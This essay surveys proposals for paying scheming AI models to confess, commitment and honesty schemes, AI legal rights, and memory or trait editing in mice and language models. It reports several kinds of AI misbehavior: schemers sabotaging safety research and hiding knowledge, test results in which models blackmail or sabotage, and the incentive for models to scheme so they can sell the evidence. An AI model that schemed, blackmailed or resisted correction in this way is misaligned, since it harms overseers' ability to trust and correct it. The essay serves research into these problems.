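*Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, 2025) proposes paying models for their help. A schemer is a model that appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Early schemers have almost no chance of seizing power themselves but could still sabotage safety research or hide what they know. Under the proposal, the developer would give a foundation money earmarked for the model's interests. In return, the model would stop its sabotage, report security flaws and demonstrate how it had been deceiving people.

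The model could spend the money on anything harmless, such as a favorite charity, computing time to reflect on its values, or running copies of itself. If it chose to run copies, it would in effect be working for its own restoration.

A developer's proposal to a model about its stored weights is an offer if the developer treats a model that refuses exactly as it would have without the proposal. This condition is harder to meet than it seems when the developer wants a confession, because a model that starts to bargain over what it will get for confessing has already revealed that it has something to confess. If it then refuses, it is worse off than if the developer had never asked.

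The developer also controls who else the model can deal with. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that an owner can lawfully forbid an AI from making any bargain that doesn't benefit the owner. By Zimmerman's test, this makes the developer resemble the factory owner who kidnaps a worker and then offers him a job. A developer may have good safety reasons for keeping others from bargaining with a dangerous model, but those reasons don't make the developer's own terms fair.

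Guive's *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion* makes a harsher proposal, in which the developer would actually delete a model's weights unless the model negotiated. This is a threat if the developer would otherwise have kept the weights, and it is an offer only if the model was already due for deletion.

### Why a model might not believe the offer

In *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, describes how little a model can check. Its developer has a great deal of control over what it remembers and sees, and researchers routinely put models in invented situations to see how they behave. A model that receives a generous offer for admitting to misconduct may reasonably conclude that it is in another experiment and that the money doesn't exist, and sometimes it would be right. Finnveden points out that in a well-known study of "sleeper agents", researchers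 put a model in a very similar position and did not follow through when it confessed.

Negotiating is riskier for the model than for the developer. Redwood Research observes that the model by default forgets the conversation, while the people involved remember what they learned. A developer could therefore begin the next conversation knowing that the model is scheming and roughly what it would accept.

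The model may not know that it has made a deal, because one set of weights can hold thousands of conversations at once and nothing said in one reaches the others. Redwood's preferred solution is to train the model on documents about the deal. The developer would then be altering the model to make it remember the deal, and the model would have to trust the developer to describe the deal accurately.

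If the developer breaks its word, the model cannot sue. The research group Forethought points out in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* that no law stops anyone from defrauding an AI system.

A developer can try to overcome these doubts by offering more. Suppose the developer would retrain a model that confessed, and the model would lose the equivalent of $100,000 in things it cares about. If the model thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer will pay, the offer has to exceed $1 million. But Redwood warns that implausibly high offers can reduce credibility. If the model's confidence halves every time the developer doubles the offer, no offer is large enough.

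### Trustees, escrow and early payment

Redwood's main answer to this problem is a foundation whose trustees could sign contracts on the model's behalf. The model would then mainly have to trust the trustees, rather than the developer, to deliver the payment. Redwood expects the legal arrangements to be difficult because no legal system was designed to make trustees serve an AI. The founders would therefore have to choose trustees who cared about the job, as well as make the legal arrangements.

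Most of the money would go into escrow, held by a third party until the model had earned it. Redwood would wait until the world had adjusted to advanced AI and people had better tools for examining a model's records and motives. They could then check whether the model had ever sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas. The foundation would have to ensure that someone kept the weights and the important conversations until then.

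The delay makes the payment worth less to an impatient model. One that valued each year 20% less than the year before would treat $1 million in 20 years as worth about $11,500 today. Redwood therefore recommends paying immediately when a model can show an improvement immediately, which would also build a record of kept promises.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, have tested such offers on a small scale. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object openly to a task instead of deceiving them, and in one version added up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75% of the time and that the researchers donated $4,000. The money had no more effect on its behavior than the chance to take its objection to Fish. Finnveden praises them for paying but notes that their original prompt contained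 false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. Fish explained the real situation when Claude asked to speak to him.

Nardo's (2025) *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* relies more on individuals. The developer would owe the money to named people with a reputation for keeping promises, who would promise to use it for the model. One reader worried that these people might be tempted to keep the money, and suggested that an escrow agent hold it while they only judged whether the model had earned it.

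Another reader objected that a model cannot tell a real contract from a forged one. Nardo had no clever solution, but thought forgery would be harder if the model had richer contact with the outside world, since a company could fake an email from a well-known person more easily than a video call. (Video calls are getting easier to fake too.)

### Published honesty rules

Finnveden proposes that developers decide in advance when they will tell models the truth, and publish the rules. Researchers could still invent scenarios for most experiments, but they would not fake offers of a deal. Developers would also choose a piece of text, the "honesty string", and never lie in a conversation that contained it. They would try to compensate any model that lost out by helping people, especially one they had deceived.

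Forethought has drafted a policy for how an imaginary company would make honest statements to its AI models. The statements go between a pair of tags that only designated staff may use, and the company filters the tags out of everyone else's messages. It trains its models to recognize the tags, logs every authorized use, and has a compliance officer publish a report each quarter. It can still test a few models with false statements between the tags, but only if it has first trained those models not to trust the tags.

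Publication helps because future models will probably learn about the policy from their training data. A company could easily forge a policy document, but years of public argument about one would be much harder to forge.

The company still trains the model to trust the tags and runs the filter, so a model that suspects the company has no independent check. Finnveden considered using a cryptographic key to prove who was speaking, but he knows of no way for a language model to verify one without outside software, which the developer could tamper with.

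Forethought mentions a stronger remedy only in a footnote. The company could sign a contract to pay penalties whenever it broke the policy. A model could not enforce that contract, but a charity that also signed it could go to court.

The draft also has the company keep the weights of all the models it deploys, unless a model asks it not to, so that it can compensate them later. Alcor's patient needed an exception like that. Someone must still work out what the model wants, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers in a retirement interview may depend on the context and on whether the model trusts Anthropic. Forethought would also like the company to be able to delete the weights quickly if hostile AIs were about to take over, because nobody could know whether those AIs would treat the stored models well.

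### Whether either side would keep its word

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that AIs would keep their promises. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that people keep promises partly because of an evolved instinct, which training is unlikely to produce in an AI. Once an AI is far more capable than people, nobody can punish it for breaking its word. A young AI might promise sincerely and still be unable to bind what it later becomes, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

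They compare the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, the buyer needs to be more than 80% sure that the car works. People cannot inspect an AI well enough to be that sure.

This argument is strong against giving an AI power now in return for generosity later, but weaker against Redwood's deals, in which the model usually does its part first and gets most of its money after someone has checked. The essay also concedes that weaker AIs may keep deals. Still, it may take years to confirm that a model has stopped sabotaging its work. The money in escrow gives the model a reason to behave in the meantime, but only if it expects people to be in charge when the payment is due.

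Developers' promises are not very secure over such periods either. Anthropic guarantees preservation only for as long as it exists and names no custodian to take over. If it went bankrupt, its creditors would probably regard the weights as one of its most valuable assets, and a buyer might not consider itself bound by the pledge. Forethought's imaginary company states only a broad intention to compensate its models. Some models could also be owed more than any company could provide. Finnveden gives the example of an AI that gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world, since no developer could give it 80% of the world's future resources in return.

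Paying models to confess to scheming might also encourage them to scheme. Transformer imagines a developer that pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. A model could conclude that it should scheme, avoid getting caught and save the evidence to sell. Redwood leans toward paying only models that are scheming, which would leave an honest model with nothing for the same work. Finnveden's promise to compensate any model that loses by helping seems fairer, and gives models less reason to misbehave first.

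Stephen Fowler, replying to Nardo, called such deals a "Faustian bargain". He feared that a model could more easily manipulate or blackmail researchers who felt they owed it something, and that some researchers would start making private deals. Another reader answered that the promises should mainly affect what people do after the dangerous period has passed. That would limit the damage a manipulative model could do, but the model would again have to wait for what it was promised.

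Peter Salib, the lawyer in the pair Salib and Goldstein, told Transformer that a deal may be bad for the model even if it is honored. Once a model admits to being dangerous, its developer has good reason to retrain it or keep it out of use. If the retraining changes the model enough, the foundation may be paying a different model from the one that confessed. The trustees could ask for a copy of the weights from before the confession, but they would need somewhere safe to run it.

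### Contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that this would make humans safer, whether or not the AIs are conscious. In their model, humans and an AI with different goals can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

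Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would achieve little by itself. A developer could obey the law and still give nearly all its computers to a newer model. The right also burdens people without benefiting them, so an AI would expect them to abolish it eventually.

Even a right that people always respected would prevent conflict only in some cases. Suppose humans exploit an obedient AI and the two sides have 5,000 to divide. The AI will obey if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans will prefer exploiting it if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. A split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans satisfies both. No split would satisfy both if they had only 3,999 to divide.

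Contracts increase the total value the two sides can share. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, both have gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, which is more than either could have won by attacking. AIs would need property rights so that nobody could confiscate their earnings. They would also need the right to sue, because if people could destroy an AI at will, their offers to it would look much more like threats. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which went after the richest Jewish merchants because it could extort the most from them. A stored mind that owned property but had no protection from its custodian would be in the same danger.

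The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 3,000, so more trades would not always be enough. The argument may still work if the two sides trade thousands of times a day, but it is weak for a retired model, whose successors do most things better. Even with these rights, the two sides could still attack each other if each expects the other to attack.

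The main worry about such rights is that they would let dangerous AIs grow rich and powerful. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI strong enough to win with almost no losses would have no reason to keep trading. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on buying weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to share copies of their weights. Giving a regulator a copy would weaken the developer's hold over the model, but would also give someone else the chance to misuse it.

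Contract rights can also harm whoever has them. Salib and Goldstein compare today's AIs to children, who can usually cancel contracts because they may agree to foolish ones. A more capable model might still agree to work for its developer forever in return for storage, so it would need the right to quit that American law gives debtors. Pan thinks legal rights would make deals easier to enforce but aren't strictly necessary. Nardo doubts that AIs could become legal persons within five to ten years.

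*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. The developer would then hold the weights much as the Norfolk clinic held the Yorks' embryo, and would have to give them back. Someone would still have to pay for the computers. It is also unclear who would own the weights when thousands of copies run from them, and the paper leaves that question to public debate. The paper would make the right inalienable, like a person's right to their own body. Copying is a good reason for this, because any copy that sold the weights would be selling all the other copies too.

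## Editing memories and dispositions in mice and language models

A custodian who edits a stored mind before restoring it may not need to threaten it or offer it anything, because the edit can make it willing. Owning its weights would do a model little good if somebody could first change what it wanted to do with them. Nobody can edit a person's mind this way yet, but researchers have given rodents fears that don't match their experience, and they can strengthen or weaken some of a language model's traits without retraining it.

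### A mouse afraid of the wrong box

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice fear a box where nothing bad had happened to them. Active neurons in these mice produce a light-sensitive protein unless the mice are eating food containing the drug doxycycline. Light from an implanted fiber can later reactivate those neurons. The researchers targeted the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which animals need to remember places and events.

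The researchers took the mice off the drug and let them explore box A, which labeled the neurons that responded to the box. Then they put the drug back in the food. The next day they gave the mice foot shocks in a different box, B, while using light to reactivate the labeled neurons. When the mice returned to box A, they froze significantly more than before, a sign of fear. They did not freeze more in box C, which the researchers had never linked to a shock.

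In the first comparison, eight mice had the light-sensitive protein and six went through the same routine without it. Those six did not come to fear box A, and in a later round, neither did nine mice that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. In another box, the edited mice froze about 25% of the time while the light was on, and no more than usual while it was off. Other edited mice avoided a chamber after researchers shocked them elsewhere while reactivating the neurons that had been active in that chamber.

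The term "false memory" overstates the result, because the researchers linked two real experiences, a visit and a shock, rather than writing a new episode. The edit also weakened a true memory, since the edited mice were less afraid of box B, where the shocks had happened, than the control mice were. The edit failed in CA1, a neighboring region, where about 30% of the neurons that responded to one box also responded to another, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus.

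### Switching a fear off and on

In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) changed the strength of connections between neurons in rats. Long-term depression (LTD) is a lasting weakening of those connections, and long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting strengthening. The researchers made the neurons that carry sound signals to the amygdala, a region central to fear, respond to light. They then paired flashes of light with foot shocks until the flashes alone frightened the rats. They measured this fear by how much less often the rats pressed a lever for sugar water.

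Fifteen minutes of slow flashes, one per second, weakened the connections, and the next day the rats showed no fear. Five one-second bursts of 100 flashes brought the fear back, and the researchers then switched it off and on a second time in the same 12 rats. The physical changes were modest in ten anesthetized rats, where the slow flashes lowered the amygdala's response to 82% of its starting level and the fast ones raised it to 118%.

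Fast bursts did not frighten rats that had never experienced the flashes together with shocks, so the bursts revived a particular memory rather than simply causing fear. However, only rats whose lever pressing fell by more than 30% on two consecutive days went on to the later stages, so the results come only from animals that had learned the fear well.

Later researchers have repeated the basic result in mice. In *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, slow flashes reduced the mice's fear of a tone for up to 14 days but left intact their fear of the box where they had been shocked.

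For a custodian, the most important later advance was creating memories without real experience. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (2019), Vetere, Tran and colleagues stimulated the neurons that respond to one odor together with a pathway that signals reward or aversion. The mice later approached or avoided the real odor, although they had never encountered it with a reward or a shock. In *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient for context fear*, researchers made mice fear a box by strengthening selected connections between neurons, then removed this artificial fear with slow flashes of light.

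Liking an odor is much simpler than remembering a promise, and a mouse can't report whether its new memory feels odd. The mouse experiments also depended on choosing the right neurons in advance, which would be easier for the custodian of an emulation. The custodian could run a copy, bring up the promise in conversation, record which simulated neurons responded, and alter their connections in the saved state. It could then test the edit on more copies. But a promise leaves traces in many other memories, such as the memory of telling a sister about it, and the custodian would have to find those too.

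### From single facts to traits

In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes one fact in a language model by adjusting a small part of its weights. In their best-known example, they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. A year later Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often failed to update facts that followed from the changed one. In 2024 Yang and colleagues showed that even a single ROME edit could sometimes severely damage a model's general performance, though later versions of the method avoided some of these collapses.

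Researchers now also edit traits. In 2025 Chen, Lindsey and colleagues, in work published by Anthropic, introduced "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. At each layer of its network, the model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers. To find the direction for sycophancy, the researchers have the model answer the same questions under instructions to be sycophantic and under instructions not to be. They average the numbers for each set of answers and subtract:

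*v* = average activity in sycophantic answers − average activity in the other answers.

While the model writes a new answer, they add a multiple of this vector to its current activity *h*:

new activity = *h* + *αv*.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) in the sycophantic answers and (1, 2) in the others. The vector would be the difference, (4, 0). With *α* at 0.5, an activity of (1, 3) would become (3, 3), and the second number, which is unrelated to sycophancy, would stay the same. A negative *α* makes the model less sycophantic.

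Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested the method on 53 traits in two open-weight models, using another AI model to score each trait. They called a trait steerable if it was not already strong and the vector raised its score by at least 10 points out of 100. They found 28 of the 53 traits steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 of the 52 they could test this way in gpt-oss-20b. Exaggeration changed most in both models, and sycophancy was among the traits that changed most in gpt-oss-20b. Traits involved in getting tasks done, such as resourcefulness and autonomy, hardly changed because the models already showed them strongly.

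Custodians might want to reduce a mind's autonomy, but Zeng and colleagues only tried adding vectors, so their results don't show how easy it would be to reduce autonomy. They also didn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same size, and gpt-oss-20b graded both its own answers and Qwen's.

Combined edits had less predictable effects. When the researchers added two vectors at once in Qwen, both traits appeared in 64 of 171 pairs. In 67 pairs one trait dominated, and in the other 40 each trait was much weaker than when its vector was added alone. A custodian who tried to make a mind both cheerful and deferential might therefore produce only a weak form of each trait.

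### What steering costs

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested a closely related method on four models, in both directions, for seven behaviors, including willingness to accept correction and "survival instinct", both of which would interest a custodian. For each behavior, Raj chose the setting that changed it most without lowering scores on three standard tests by more than a fixed limit, then checked that setting on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points.

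Real trait vectors changed behavior much more than random ones of equal size. But settings that passed the three tests could still damage abilities the tests did not measure, and a change in multiple-choice answers did not always carry over to free writing.

Stronger steering does more damage. Across the 50 behaviors in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the coherence of steered answers averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 when researchers simply asked the model for the behavior. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), making Llama models more emotional or creative sharply reduced their accuracy, though the larger model lost less. A custodian who needs a mind's skills therefore can't increase its loyalty without limit.

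*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a gentler method, called activation capping, that acts only when a model strays from its usual assistant character. The method sets a minimum for activity in the direction of that character and raises the activity if it falls below the minimum. It is meant to keep models from drifting into harmful characters, but a custodian could use something similar to alter a mind only when it began to rebel.

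These controls don't work equally well in every language and role. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), minimums set in English did not transfer to other languages. In *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, the model represented the same trait differently when playing a different character. Someone examining a model for edits should therefore question it in several languages and roles.

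Steering changes a model's activity while it runs but leaves its stored weights unchanged. If a custodian steered a mind this way, comparing its stored record with an outside copy would not reveal the steering.

### Asking the model whether it noticed

In 2025 Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether models can detect such interference (Lindsey 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). Lindsey first recorded a model's activity when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert a thought into its activity, inserted the result of the subtraction in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report noticing an inserted thought before mentioning the word, and to identify the thought.

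Claude Opus 4.1 reported inserted thoughts successfully about 20% of the time, at the best strength and point in the network. None of the publicly released models Lindsey tested reported an inserted thought in 100 trials without one, so their false-alarm rate was probably below 3%. Inserting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which suggests it was not just becoming agreeable. The model usually missed insertions that were too weak, and it rambled about the concept or produced nonsense when they were too strong.

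Most of this success depended on the warning. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an insertion, but also in 20% of those without one. Its answer suggested that it had recognized the concept in only 2 of 50 trials.

An examiner therefore learns very little from a mind's denial that it was edited. Suppose a custodian has edited half of the minds it restores, and edited minds notice 20% of the time. If a mind reports no interference, the chance that it is unedited rises from 50% to only 56%. If edited minds notice only 4% of the time, the rate for models without a warning, the chance rises to 51%.

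Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar ability in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied that anyone had inserted a concept earlier in the conversation, even though its internal activity contained clear signs of the insertion, which faded in the last layers. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

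The Qwen model was still poor at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information, when perfect answers would have carried about 3.17. But the jump in detection means a custodian could influence the result by choosing what the mind reads before anyone questions it. An examiner who could inspect the mind's activity directly might learn more than one who only talked to it.

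Both experiments used brief, specific concepts that were unrelated to the conversation. If a custodian made a mind more grateful, the mind would probably find the change harder to notice, because gratitude can seem appropriate in almost any conversation and the mind would have no recent, less grateful state to compare it with.

### Loyalty that fails in new situations

Even an edit that the mind cannot detect may not do what the custodian wants. Developers have the same problem when a model they trained to behave well doesn't do so in new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, and its misbehavior rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

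Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas. The model trained on this smaller dataset also did better in a broader audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

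In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In smaller models, the benefits of this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning. But models did not fully absorb the training. They answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what "you" believed, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

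Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases that resemble the tests makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They worked mostly with small and mid-sized models, and they don't fully understand why the better methods work.

They aimed to make Claude safer, but a custodian who wanted a loyal servant would face the same choice of methods. Training the mind to turn down job offers might produce a servant who refuses them but leaves when a different kind of opportunity arises. Teaching it why service is right would probably work better, and would also enable it to defend the edit sincerely and at length, so the edits that last longest may also produce the most convincing approval.

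### Approval that the edit produced

Suppose a custodian adds gratitude and a taste for service to a woman's stored mind, restores her, and asks whether she objects to the edit. She says she is happier than she has ever been. Her answer can't justify the edit, because she would give it whether or not the edit was good for her.

Lindsey produced a small version of this in Claude, using single words rather than commitments. In one experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had inserted the concept of bread into its activity before the forced answer, the model was more likely to accept Lindsey's choice of word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Inserting the concept afterwards had no such effect.

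A philosopher might reply that the woman's new values are still her own. Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1970s that if someone fully identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how they came to have it. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) challenges this with the story of a dean who wants Beth, a talented but easygoing philosopher, to be as productive as her colleague Ann. The dean has Beth secretly brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now gladly works all the time, but Mele thinks she lacks Ann's autonomy.

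Even if Frankfurt is right that Beth's values are now her own, that doesn't justify a custodian's editing, because whether the dean was entitled to change her values is a separate question. Others may have to respect what Beth wants today, including a wish to keep working, without treating that wish as permission for what the dean did earlier.

If the edited woman doesn't want the edit reversed, reversing it would mean editing her a second time against her will. If an unedited saved state survives, somebody can restore it and leave her as she is, though the two women will then have to settle who owns their property, including the house.

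Her objections would be much more informative than her approval. If she complains despite the added gratitude, the edit has probably harmed her badly or failed to work, and either possibility is a reason to investigate.

### Upbringing and therapy

Parents and therapists also shape what people approve of. A child whose parents teach her to value hard work will probably grow up to thank them for it. If we give her thanks some weight, it may seem unfair to give the edited woman's thanks none.

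But approval is weak evidence about an upbringing as well. Many adults who grew up in strict sects defend the way their parents raised them, and outsiders rarely treat this as proof that the sect is good for children. A better justification for parents is that a child has to get her first values from somewhere and has no settled ones to overwrite, whereas an adult who goes into storage already has values. Parents also have to compete with teachers, friends and books, while a custodian can make every change before the mind meets anyone else.

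Therapy is a closer comparison, because it changes adults. A patient usually asks for it, knows roughly what the therapist is trying to do, and can stop coming. She can also compare her new attitudes with her old ones, and the rat experiments suggest why. Some rats lost their fear after repeated flashes without shocks, much as a patient does in exposure therapy, and the fast bursts that had revived the weakened memory did not bring this fear back. Nabavi and colleagues concluded that losing a fear through experience is not the same as weakening the original connections. A patient who gets over a fear of dogs still remembers having been afraid and what changed her mind, but a custodian could remove those memories along with the fear.

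A custodian could also imitate therapy. It could run the woman through ten years of patient conversation in a few days, rewind her whenever she became suspicious, and keep the version that was persuaded. Her memories would all be true, and every step would have seemed reasonable to her. This would still be manipulation, because she would not know what the conversations were for and could not leave. Slow persuasion can therefore be as bad as a direct edit she didn't ask for, and a direct edit she did ask for may be better than both.

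### Edits requested before storage

Someone dying in pain might ask the custodian to remove the memory of their last month before restoring them. The custodian can then justify the edit by that request and doesn't need the person's approval afterward. Asking for approval is still somewhat useful, since the restored person can report any problems they notice with the edit.

The request should cover only the changes it describes. A clause that allows "adjustments for the customer's wellbeing" could be used to remove a phobia, but also to make the customer grateful to the company. A request should also count for little if the person had no real choice about making it. If a storage firm accepts only customers who agree to become more cooperative, a dying man may sign because he needs to be stored, even if he doesn't want the change.

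The case is harder when someone freely asks to wake up content to serve, perhaps in return for cheaper storage. People may change themselves in many ways, and some take vows of obedience, but a monk who loses his vocation can leave. American law gives people who work off a debt the same freedom to quit. An edit that removes the wish to quit would leave the person with a right they would never use. A custodian should therefore refuse the request, or at least have no financial interest in granting it.

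### Repair

Some stored minds will need editing before they can run, because disks fail and brain scans have gaps. Such a mind can't say how it wants to be repaired. Refusing every unrequested edit would leave it in storage, so consent can't be the only standard.

A repair should restore what was there, as far as an older backup, letters and friends' memories can establish it. Some of what seems lost may still be in the record. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Guskjolen and colleagues used light to recover memories that mice had formed in infancy and forgotten by adulthood. A repairer should therefore look for a missing memory before inventing one, and leave a gap where there is no evidence of what was there. Repair can also mean undoing somebody else's edit. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests subtracting persona vectors to correct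 unwanted traits a model picked up in later training.

A repairer will make mistakes, and the repaired mind may not notice them. The mice lost part of a true memory, and Raj's steered models lost abilities that the three tests did not cover. The repairer should therefore keep the damaged original so that someone can try again with better methods and, when the mind wakes, tell it what has changed.

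Repair most easily becomes manipulation when the missing memories concern the repairer. Suppose damage has erased a man's memory of the week he negotiated with his storage firm, and the firm holds a contract in which he promised ten years of work. The firm could insert a memory of him signing it gladly. Even if that memory were accurate, the firm should leave the gap unfilled and show him the contract after he wakes, when he can ask someone else whether the signature is his.

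## Technical protections for a stored mind

A dishonest custodian, unlike an honest repairer, will not keep the original record or admit what has changed, and a mind probably can't feel that somebody has edited it. Protecting a stored mind therefore means making edits either visible to outsiders, which takes little computation, or impossible. Making them impossible on a machine that the custodian owns would require cryptography that nobody can yet run at a useful speed.

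### A fingerprint kept by somebody else

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing the file changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. If a file contains only the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", its SHA-256 hash starts with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the start of the hash to ef537f25.

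Suppose a woman gives her brother the hash of her emulation before she goes into storage. The custodian later weakens a few thousand simulated synapses to remove her memory of its promise to restore her for free. The edited file is the same size and runs normally, but its hash no longer matches the one her brother has, so he can tell that something is wrong without understanding the file.

A single damaged bit on a failing disk causes a mismatch just as a rewritten personality does, so a mismatch doesn't show what changed. If the woman had divided a one-petabyte file into a million pieces and hashed each one, her brother could find the pieces that differ, and the list of hashes would take up only 32 megabytes. Hashing the whole file or its pieces can reveal editing but can't prevent it.

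Someone can sometimes work out a short text from its hash. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted the hash of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper so that he could later prove he had known it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones. A petabyte of brain data is too large to guess this way, but someone could guess an instruction such as "do not restore me before 2100" unless its author added a long random number before hashing it.

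A more serious weakness is that the custodian can keep both the original and the edited version, hash the original whenever the brother asks, and run the edited one. To detect this, the brother would have to read the disk himself and watch the machine load it, or rely on attestation, a cryptographic record produced by the hardware of which program and data it is running.

The restored woman cannot check for herself whether her record was altered, because the custodian controls everything she sees. If she asks for proof, it can show her a screen with two matching hashes. She can't compare them with a hash she remembers, because the hash can be calculated only from the finished record, and adding a memory of it would change the record. If she calculates the hash herself, the custodian supplies the file and runs every step of her calculation. If she calls her brother, the custodian connects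 the call and can impersonate him. Her brother therefore has to make the check from outside, before anyone relies on what she says.

### Splitting the key

The woman can also encrypt her record and keep the key away from the custodian. A custodian who can't read the record can still damage it or replace it with an older one, but can't edit it to make her grateful. If one person held the key, that person could charge for it, so the woman should divide the key among several people.

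In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people so that no one person can recover it. Suppose the key is the number 7. Its owner picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives each of three people one point on it: 11 at *x* = 1, 15 at *x* = 2 and 19 at *x* = 3. Any two of them can draw the line and find where it crosses the axis. One person can't, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real versions use large numbers and slightly different arithmetic, and they use curves when more than two people must cooperate. No advance in computing can break the method, because a single share contains no information about the key.

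Suppose each person with a share, like each backup keeper earlier, has a 20% chance of losing it or refusing to help and a 2% chance of misusing it, independently of the others. The risks are then:

| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can assemble the key | Chance that enough holders misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 0.01% |
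| 5 of 5 | 67% | almost zero |

Three unencrypted copies had a 0.8% chance of loss and a 5.9% chance of misuse. Encrypting the file and requiring two of five key shares to open it lowers both risks. The encrypted file must also survive, but many people can keep copies because it is useless without the key. Requiring all five shares is a bad idea because any holder could then refuse to cooperate until paid.

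Split keys prevent editing only while the record stays encrypted. Once the key holders give the assembled key to the host that will run the mind, the host can read and change the record, and the key holders would see no sign of the change.

### A home that the host cannot enter

Steve Witham considered a mind already running on someone else's computer in *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?* (Witham 1993), a message to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of people who hoped to protect privacy through cryptography. He asked whether a program could ever verify that it had privacy, and whether an upload could stay safe if somebody copied it and tortured the copy. He let readers assume strong encryption and tamper-proof computers, but still found the question hard.

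In "Secure homes for digital people" (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a scheme that aims to prevent any copy of the mind from running outside a protected program, its home, rather than giving the mind a way to check its surroundings. Inside, the occupant controls the surroundings, decides which messages to hear and how to perceive visitors, and can pause for as long as it likes. Replying to readers, Christiano called the problem a fun cryptography puzzle that might suit science fiction, and expected the protection to remain too expensive for most digital people.

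The main tool is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that anyone can run it on ordinary inputs and get ordinary outputs without seeing how it works. The usual definition, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

A person keeps changing, so Christiano scrambles a small controller program that contains a secret key and moves the person forward one step at a time:

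1. It checks its own signature on the person's encrypted state.
2. It decrypts the state with the secret key.
3. It runs the person for one step on whatever has arrived from outside.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state, and sends out anything the person chose to say.

If a host alters the stored state, its signature becomes invalid and the controller won't run it. Altering the scrambled controller itself will almost certainly produce nonsense. This is the only protection considered so far that would prevent editing while the mind is running, even on the custodian's own machine.

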